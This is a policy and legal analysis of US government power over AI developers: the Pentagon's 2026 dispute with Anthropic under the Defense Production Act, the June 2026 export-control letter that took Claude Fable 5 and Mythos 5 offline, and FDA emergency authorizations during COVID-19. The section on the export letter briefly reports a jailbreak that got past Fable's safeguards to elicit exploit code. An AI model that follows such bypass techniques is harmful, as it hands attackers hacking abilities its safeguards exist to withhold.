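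Hegseth's main reason was control. He told Amodei that he wouldn't let a company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. He also had a practical problem, because Claude was then the only AI model in the Pentagon's classified systems. "We need them and we need them now," a defence official told Axios. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) later argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. The statement is from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda.

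The facts of this case weaken that worry, though it is reasonable about suppliers in general. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, the company might have sued or declined to renew the contract, but it could not have switched Claude off during an operation.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He said that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably, and that others could undermine democratic values.

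### Dropping the contract limits or retraining the model

Accounts differ on what Hegseth would have ordered. Anthropic's head of policy, who was at the meeting, described a threat to compel service without the contractual restrictions. A defence official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt the model itself, without any safeguards.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, treats these as separate demands because Title I is much clearer about existing products than about new ones. He quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, who found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can make a company accept contracts for things it doesn't ordinarily produce. Baker thinks the text doesn't go that far, and that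 Congress should clearly grant this power if it wants agencies to have it.

Rozenshtein expected the two sides to argue roughly as follows.

| | Drop the contract limits | Retrain the model |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's reading | The model stays the same and only the terms change. The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. | Retraining is a service, which the Act defines to include developing critical technology. |
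| Anthropic's reading | The limits are part of the service, and the company offers Claude to nobody without them. | A retrained model is a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand one. |

To override Anthropic's contractual usage limits, the Pentagon would probably have had to rely on the Act's allocation power. A company can normally refuse a rated order from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale, and Anthropic's limits look very much like such terms. The Commerce Department could direct otherwise, but the allocation power avoids the problem because it lets the president set the conditions. Rozenshtein thought the power's broad wording arguably favoured the government. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

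The district court's later findings would probably strengthen the Pentagon's argument. In August the court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". That helped Anthropic in that case, because a company with no access to a deployed model can't easily sabotage it. In a dispute over the DPA, the same finding would suggest that removing the limits leaves the product unchanged. The Pentagon could add that Anthropic already gave it looser terms than it gave commercial customers, so the terms were negotiable. Anthropic's best answer would be that the two disputed limits had applied to the Pentagon's work from the start.

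Anthropic would have had a much stronger case against retraining. It could have argued that a retrained model was a product it didn't supply, and invoked the major questions doctrine. Axios reported a consultant's suggestion that Anthropic could also argue that Claude was custom-built government software, not the kind of commercial product the Act covers. That defence seems weaker, since Anthropic was already supplying the custom version to the government.

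The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders that support their other powers. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because Congress had chosen not to give it that authority. The DPA expressly authorises some compulsion, so the Pentagon would start from a better position than the FBI did. Even so, Rozenshtein thought judges might be reluctant to force a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

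Retraining also raises a free speech question. If a developer's training choices are expression, an order to remove Claude's safeguards would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that the First Amendment protects some decisions about what an algorithm shows people, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Courts have not settled whether it covers training an AI model.

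### The outcome

Hegseth never invoked the Act. A little over an hour before his deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The district court pointed out that a DPA order would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, yet days later the government was calling it a threat.

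Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different supply chain laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented because she did not think "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

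On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

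Neither ruling decides whether the DPA would have let Hegseth compel Anthropic, but the litigation suggests that such an order might be hard to stop quickly. Bullock expected a company in Anthropic's position to obey under protest, since disobedience is a crime. It would then ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get. But when Anthropic asked the Washington court to suspend its designation, the court refused after four weeks. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". A company that had to retrain a model while waiting might finish the work before a judge ruled.

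An official may not need to issue an order because, as Baker observes, the mere availability of a power can be enough leverage to get a result. By the time of Hegseth's threat, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic held out, and in June the Commerce Department took two of its models offline with an export-control letter.

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed threatening to use the DPA to pressure Nvidia's board into reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying the discussions "never happened". The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the Act gives a president no power over a private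 company's personnel, although an official told the Post that it could force Nvidia to move production to less profitable military work.

### How far each use would intrude on the model board

A reporting mandate would let Commerce collect its own reports without changing any of the model board's decisions. Biden's order also imposed no requirements on existing independent regulators. It excluded them from its definition of "agency" and only encouraged them to help.

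The board's existence might prevent a new reporting mandate. Under Title VII, the government may collect information only after confirming that no federal agency already has adequate data. If the board already received the information Commerce wanted in licence applications, Commerce would have to explain why that wasn't adequate. Commerce might still meet the requirement by asking about something the board doesn't cover, such as how useful a model would be to weapons manufacturers.

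The main danger of a second reporting system is that the president could be better informed than the board. Title VII's confidentiality rule doesn't clearly entitle another agency to see what companies report, so Commerce could refuse to share it. A developer might report a worrying test result to Commerce but not to the board, which would then have to discover it through an inspection. Congress could avoid this by requiring companies to send the board a copy of anything they report under the DPA.

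Compulsion could go much further, depending on what the board's licence covers. If the board licensed a system without restricting its uses, but the developer's contracts forbade autonomous weapons, an order to drop that contract term would change how the military uses the system without contradicting any decision of the board. If the board had made the same restriction a condition of the licence, the president would be ordering the company to break federal law. The company's lawyers would have a much better reason to refuse than Anthropic had, and the board itself could sue. The president could still argue that section 707 protects the company from penalties for obeying.

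An order to retrain a licensed model could bypass the board if the retraining fell below the board's compute threshold. Removing safeguards from a finished model probably takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it. Commerce's 2024 draft counted this kind of adjustment as training, but required a report only if a single run exceeded 10^26 operations. If the model board's statute also measured each run separately, a company could strip the safeguards from a licensed system on the president's orders without needing a new licence. If the statute instead treated a substantially altered model as a new system, and counted all the computing power that went into it, the company would have to apply again and wait up to 30 days. An order to deploy the altered system before then would conflict with the statute.

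## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter under export-control law, and by that night the company had cut off every customer from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first time the US government had forced a frontier AI model off the market, and it did so without relying on a declared emergency or the Defense Production Act. The controls lasted 18 days. No independent board reviewed the models before their release or had a say in withdrawing or restoring them.

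### The voluntary system of 2 June

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. It gave the model to 12 American companies and then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their systems before attackers gained similar abilities.

President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) declares no emergency and cites no specific statute as its authority. Under section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they select with officials. The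 section also provides that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the tests and the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic therefore released its next models before the system was due. The order also left large gaps for the agencies to fill. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long a model can stay with such partners before public release.

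### From release to shutdown

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns the Treasury Secretary about a way around Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Commerce's letter arrives |
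| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around those safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's Andy Jassy mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and officials told him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

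The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. The company source described a 1 p.m. call in which Anthropic was told of a "national security threat" but given no details. Both accounts could be true, in which case Anthropic knew officials were worried but had only 90 minutes' notice of the deadline.

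Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. It did not order a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

### How an is-informed letter works

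An is-informed letter is a private letter from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs an export licence for a named item or activity. Commerce normally has to publish a rule to impose a new licence requirement on an industry, but the letter takes effect immediately, without public comment.

Commerce has fairly often sent these letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national in the world.

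Export controls stopped depending on IEEPA in 2018, so Lutnick didn't need a declared emergency, and the National Emergencies Act's modest checks, such as yearly renewal, didn't apply. The public learned of the letter from Anthropic's announcement and could read the text only after Bloomberg published it four days later.

### Whether export law covers access to a model

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, restricts exports for military-intelligence uses in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. It also lets Commerce notify a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to such a use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but reports no known precedent for applying such a finding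 to every foreign person regardless of country. Commerce could answer that a Russian officer can open an account from anywhere. That may justify wider controls on new accounts, but it does little to explain why a known engineer on Anthropic's staff needed a licence.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (FindLaw). But it applies only to technology that the government has identified through a separate interagency process with a public comment period. Nobody could have completed that process for two models released three days earlier, so Commerce would have to show that it had already identified a broader category that included them. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026),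 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the process.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. He said export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but is-informed letters don't require their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). That is a good answer under the military-intelligence regulation but a weaker one under section 4817, where the power to send a letter depends on a prior interagency process.

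A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user types a prompt and reads an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department concluded that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

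Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. The second reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they help people build cyberweapons. Rozenshtein (2026) considers this arguable in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. It is the better argument, but it supports controls on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. Commerce's authority is clearest over the weights, and a letter limited to them would have affected some of Anthropic's employees and left Fable online.

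Anthropic could also have invoked the published-software exception in 15 C.F.R. 734.7, which excludes widely distributed software from export controls. For Fable, this would have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best defence on the export question, which is that users never receive the software. Software that nobody receives is hard to call published. The argument would have been even weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

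Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, but he wrote that before the text became public.

### Limits on going to court

A company has few ways to challenge such a letter in court. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts export-control functions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public comment on rules and let judges set aside arbitrary decisions. The company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its statutory authority, but in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court limited the statutory claim to extreme cases and warned that it rarely succeeds. A judge could probably decide whether access to a model is an export, but not whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the letter.

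Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the models were informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to stop.

### The security case and the company's reply

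Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no details. Officials made the fuller case through the press:

- Amazon had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards to Mythos's hacking abilities, and the NSA had checked the finding and agreed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.
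- David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.
- The NSA had wanted emergency controls even before Fable's release. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

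Anthropic disputes most of this. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem and said it had quickly cut off the telecoms company when asked. Anthropic also says that the government approved Fable's release.

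The company's best evidence comes from tests it ran later. In one case Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited a flaw, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried could do the same, including its small, older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also reported that Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named that centre when a member of Congress asked who in the department assesses such risks. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

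On this evidence, the jailbreak looks minor. The administration's stronger argument is that a worse one could follow. Anthropic accepts that no safeguard is perfect and that someone will probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually, and it says the model behind Fable's safeguards is better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. But that argument supports closer testing before release more than a 90-minute deadline.

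### Whether it was retaliation

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon in February. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the controls online as proof that he had been right to expel the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. One source told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that if Anthropic couldn't prevent jailbreaks, an "attitude fix" might be enough, though a change in attitude wouldn't address a technical danger. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon's earlier measures were retaliation, but her ruling didn't concern the export controls.

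There is also evidence against the theory. The complaint came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The NSA's concerns predated the jailbreak, and a White House official said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back a model too.

Most likely, officials had a real security concern about a company they already distrusted, and reacted more harshly because of that distrust. Lutnick could have settled much of the doubt by giving reasons in the letter.

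### The withdrawal and GPT-5.6

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for official tests. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The Center for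 Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that the settlement produced no published standard for what triggered the controls or what satisfied the government.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had requested the change. The administration cleared the model for broad release on 8 July.

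In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409, but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) listed basic facts that outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

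The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together give the president a licensing system that Congress never enacted. The progressive think tank's evidence is mostly about behaviour, such as OpenAI changing its launch two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline, then waiting for clearance. An administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the government. Kessler said in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't use the voluntary process.

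The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, but section 5 preserves every power that departments already have under other laws. Lutnick's letter therefore didn't breach the order, even though it required Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" only ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic could not have sued over a breach anyway, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

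For those 18 days, Anthropic legally needed a license to serve foreign users. OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone, but it had good reason to expect a letter if it did, so "de facto licensing" describes its position fairly well. The claim that a lasting system exists is harder to judge because it rests largely on two cases and a document that few people have seen.

A developer might well prefer a formal licensing law, which would at least specify which models need approval and how long the government has to decide.

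### What a board would have added, and what speed gained

| | The June 2026 letter | The model board |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Commerce Secretary, without formal approval from other departments | Five members with fixed terms |
| When the formal decision came | Three days after release | Before training or deployment, within 30 days |
| Who was covered | One company | Every developer above the compute threshold |
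| Evidence | Mostly verbal, from a competitor's report and unpublished government assessments | A licence application and the board's own inspections |
| Court review | Very narrow | Ordinary review of whether the decision was arbitrary, unless Congress exempted the board |

The review before release matters most. Anthropic had notified the government about Fable several times and tested it with officials, but nobody had to make a formal decision, so the two sides could later disagree about whether the government had approved it. A licence would have settled that. The board would also have examined Fable's safeguards before hundreds of millions of people could use the model, though it might still have missed the jailbreak.

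Because the government acted alone, it could remove both models about a day after Jassy's warning and less than five hours after the letter arrived. If the jailbreak had given attackers Mythos's full abilities, this speed could have prevented serious harm. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers lost very little, because weaker models that could do the same work stayed online. Defenders lost more, because the organisations using Mythos 5 to repair critical software went without it for at least two weeks.

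The model board could have acted almost as quickly. Its 30-day period applies to licence applications, not to pause orders, and its five members can vote in an afternoon if their procedures allow it. The letter was probably only hours faster than a pause order would have been, and restoring access still took 18 days of negotiation.

A pause would also have suited the danger better. Export law deals with foreigners, but anyone could use the supposed flaw in the model. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have fully complied with the letter while leaving the same jailbreak available to every American user, including criminals.

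## FDA emergency authorizations under political pressure during COVID-19

Congress can give a regulator a faster way to make decisions in an emergency, rather than letting officials bypass the regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines, vaccines and medical devices can go on sale, has had this option since 2004. In a declared emergency, it can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which allows the use of an unapproved medical product on a lower standard of evidence than approval requires. In 2020 the White House pressured the FDA over three EUA decisions.

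The FDA is an expert agency inside the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), not an independent regulator. The health secretary can overrule it, and HHS (2026) announced its four new senior leaders in September 2026. The president can dismiss its commissioner at will, but since *Slaughter*, the members of most commissions are about as easy to dismiss. Stephen Hahn, the commissioner in 2020, had no protection from removal, so anything that protected the FDA's decisions must have been something other than job security.

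### How an EUA works

The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* gives the power to the health secretary, who has delegated it to the FDA. The process has five steps:

1. An official finds that an emergency exists or could well arise. For a pandemic, the health secretary must find a public health emergency that could affect national security and involves a disease or a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent.
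2. The secretary declares that the situation justifies EUAs and publishes the declaration. The president doesn't have to declare a national emergency.
3. The FDA assesses the product. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, with no adequate, approved and available alternative. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. Where feasible, the FDA first consults other health officials, including the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency.
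4. The FDA sets conditions. For example, doctors must tell patients about the product's known risks and their right to refuse it, and someone must monitor side effects.
5. The FDA reviews the EUA periodically. It can revise or revoke the EUA if the product no longer passes the test or if public health requires it. Otherwise the EUA lasts until the secretary's declaration ends.

Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence from well-controlled trials. For an emergency use authorization (EUA), the FDA must consider such trials only "if available". Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) cite the FDA's 2017 guidance, which says the EUA standard, "may be effective", requires a lower level of evidence. Hahn later said of that wording, "there's a lot of gray in 'may.'"

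The law also resolves a conflict that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act leave open. It applies "notwithstanding" the normal approval rules, so a company can sell a product under an EUA without breaking them. An EUA can't require the company to sell the product.

Courts provide little protection against a bad EUA, because the statute commits these decisions to the agency's discretion. But the FDA must publish each authorization and revocation with its reasons, so outsiders can at least criticise the evidence.

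### The main account of the pressure

The fullest account comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, the Democratic-led panel that also investigated the meatpackers. In its report on the FDA, published in August 2022, less than three months before the midterm elections, the panel accused the Trump administration of a "crusade against FDA".

The report's evidence is better than its tone suggests. It quotes emails and text messages from the time and draws on a long interview with Hahn, a Trump nominee, in which Republican staff also asked questions. The transcript, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Stephen M. Hahn, M.D* (2022), is often milder than the report. Hahn was recalling events from more than a year earlier, so the messages are more reliable on dates.

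### Hydroxychloroquine

On 19 March 2020 Trump said hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, "could be a game changer" against COVID-19. Two days later he cited a French study of 36 patients and called for its immediate use. The FDA granted the drug an emergency use authorization (EUA) for some hospital patients on 28 March.

The evidence was thin. In its letter, the FDA cited laboratory results and "anecdotal clinical data in case series", and Hahn named the French study as the main one. Other early results did not support the drug. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* describes a randomised trial of 30 patients in which 13 of the 15 who took the drug had cleared the virus after a week, compared with 14 of the 15 who didn't.

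Hahn said that Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, made the decision and that he agreed with it. They also had practical reasons, since researchers needed supplies for clinical trials and other patients depended on the drug for its approved uses. The president's enthusiasm may well have hurried them, but their reasons were respectable because the drug had a long safety record and the disease had no treatment.

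Better evidence arrived in June from RECOVERY, a large British trial that assigned hospital patients to treatments at random. *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a review of the research, gives the results:

| | Patients | Deaths within 28 days | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 421 | 27.0% |
| Usual care | 3,155 | 790 | 25.0% |

The difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3% fewer deaths with the drug to 23% more, so a large benefit was very unlikely. By mid-June, RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial had stopped giving the drug to new patients, according to *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*. The FDA revoked the EUA on 15 June, 79 days after granting it.

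The pressure then increased. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, wanted a new EUA covering people outside hospital. Steven Hatfill, a volunteer working for him, drafted the request and passed it to the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit, which submitted it on 6 July. Hatfill told a doctor there never to mention his name and the White House together. The FDA refused the request around 10 August.

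Hahn told the subcommittee that Navarro's relentlessness amounted to pressure, but that he had not based any decision on it. When Republican staff asked whether Navarro had made him uncomfortable, Hahn said he wouldn't put it that way.

Navarro's allies also tried to bypass the FDA. In late August, Senator Ron Johnson told them that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, would ask Health Secretary Alex Azar to issue whatever approval HHS could. The statute gives the secretary the power to issue EUAs, so Azar could probably have signed one without the FDA. But no EUA followed, and Johnson reported that almost nobody else in the administration wanted anything to do with the drug. The law gave the FDA little protection here, and the agency was lucky that Azar didn't step in.

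RECOVERY hadn't tested the wider use that Navarro wanted. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* later found no evidence that the drug prevented hospital admissions or deaths among higher-risk patients treated in the community. Regulators closed that part of the trial early, so it was too small to settle the question, but its results give no reason to think the FDA was wrong to refuse.

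### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, and it contains their antibodies. Hahn said the FDA had struggled to persuade universities to run randomised trials of it. In April 2020 the agency instead set up a programme with the Mayo Clinic that gave patients plasma and recorded their outcomes but had no untreated comparison group.

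By the end of July the FDA was preparing to issue an EUA around the second week of August. NIH director Francis Collins and other officials objected that the data were too weak, and the FDA paused to analyse more. On 22 August Trump tweeted that "the deep state, or whoever" at the FDA was hoping to delay treatments and vaccines until after the November election. Hahn phoned him that afternoon and said a decision was close or already made. The FDA issued the EUA the next day, on the eve of the Republican National Convention.

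Hahn emphatically denied that the tweet had caused the EUA. He said that Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biologics centre, had largely decided a week earlier. That is plausible because the FDA had favoured an EUA since July, but Marks's email calling the EUA "a definite go" doesn't prove Hahn's account, because Marks sent it on the evening after the tweet. The pressure probably affected the timing and publicity more than the decision itself.

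Hahn badly overstated the benefit of plasma at a White House press conference. Marks had told him of "a 35% improvement in survival" after seven days among patients who were under 80, weren't on ventilators, and had received plasma rich in antibodies within three days of diagnosis. Hahn told the press that if the data held up, plasma would have saved 35 out of 100 people sick with COVID-19.

He had confused a relative reduction with an absolute one. A 35% relative reduction prevents 35 deaths among 100 patients only if all 100 would otherwise have died. The Mayo Clinic's results for a wider group of patients show the same relative difference. About 13.7% of those who got plasma with few antibodies died within seven days, compared with 8.9% of those who got plasma with many:

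Relative reduction: (13.7 − 8.9) ÷ 13.7 ≈ 35%

Absolute reduction: 13.7 − 8.9 = 4.8, or about 5 deaths in every 100 patients

Hahn's figure was therefore about seven times too high. The difference of 5 in 100 came from comparing only stronger plasma with weaker plasma, so it couldn't show that either was better than no plasma.

Hahn apologised on Twitter the next day without asking HHS or the White House for permission. Trump and Azar had made similar claims at the press conference, and according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, neither corrected them. An HHS adviser argued that no correction was necessary because the figure was accurate as a relative reduction. It was, but Hahn had misstated its meaning to the public.

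The RECOVERY trial then tested plasma against usual care in more than 11,000 hospital patients. In results published in 2021, 24% of patients in each group died within 28 days, so plasma made no measurable difference to mortality.

### The vaccine guidance and the December call

For vaccines, the FDA decided in summer 2020 to ask for more than the statute's minimum. It wanted data from large final-stage trials with a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half the participants had been followed for that long. It chose this period because its experience and published research suggested that most serious side effects would appear by then. It informally told manufacturers about these requirements while they were designing their trials.

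The requirement mattered politically because it made it harder for a company to apply by election day, 3 November. To do so, a company would have needed to give half its participants their final dose by about 4 September. Only three companies had begun final-stage trials in the United States by September.

The FDA sent its formal guidance to HHS and the White House for clearance that month. Meadows and other officials objected to the two-month period. On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it. Hahn told the subcommittee that officials were concerned about getting vaccines out quickly to save lives and about settling who would pay for them. He refused to change the text because he thought the press would find out and people would trust the vaccines less.

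By 29 September Marks was ready to give up on the guidance if nobody cleared it that day. But the FDA had to publish briefing papers before an upcoming public meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. On 6 October it released those papers, with the two-month requirement in an appendix. Hahn notified the White House but didn't ask for permission. Meadows called later that day to say the formal guidance was approved, and Hahn said the FDA hadn't changed any of it.

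Pfizer and BioNTech applied for an EUA on 20 November. The outside advisers discussed the vaccine in public on 10 December, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to authorize it. Early the next morning Trump tweeted that the FDA was a "big, old, slow turtle" and told Hahn to get the vaccines out. The FDA issued the EUA later that day.

The press reported that Meadows had phoned Hahn and threatened to make him resign if the FDA didn't act by the end of the day. Hahn instead recalled a forceful call in which Meadows made a remark, possibly about Hahn's job, that he didn't fully hear. When he asked what Meadows meant, Meadows hung up. In a friendlier call later that day, they attributed the exchange to the heat of the moment. Asked directly, Hahn said that Meadows "did not say to me that you will be fired". The subcommittee did not mention that denial in its account of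 the call.

The FDA had already made its decision when Meadows spoke on 11 December, so he could have sped up the paperwork by a few hours at most.

### What held and what gave way

The FDA applied the same statute in all three cases, but the vaccine decision had more protection around it.

| | Hydroxychloroquine | Convalescent plasma | Pfizer's vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who requested the EUA | An agency inside HHS | An HHS assistant secretary | The manufacturers |
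| Standard of evidence | "May be effective" | "May be effective" | "May be effective", plus two months' median follow-up in a large trial |
| Main evidence | Laboratory results and small studies | Stronger plasma compared with weaker | A large randomised trial |
| Public meeting of outside advisers beforehand | No | No | Yes |

The two-month standard stayed in place mainly because the FDA had committed to it early. Manufacturers had already built it into their trials by the time the White House objected, so withholding the formal document changed very little. Hahn said the delay did not affect how companies ran their studies.

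The outside advisers helped because their meeting gave the FDA a legal reason to publish and its date was hard to move. When an HHS official asked the FDA to hold one of the committee's meetings earlier, Hahn resisted because the agency had already given public notice.

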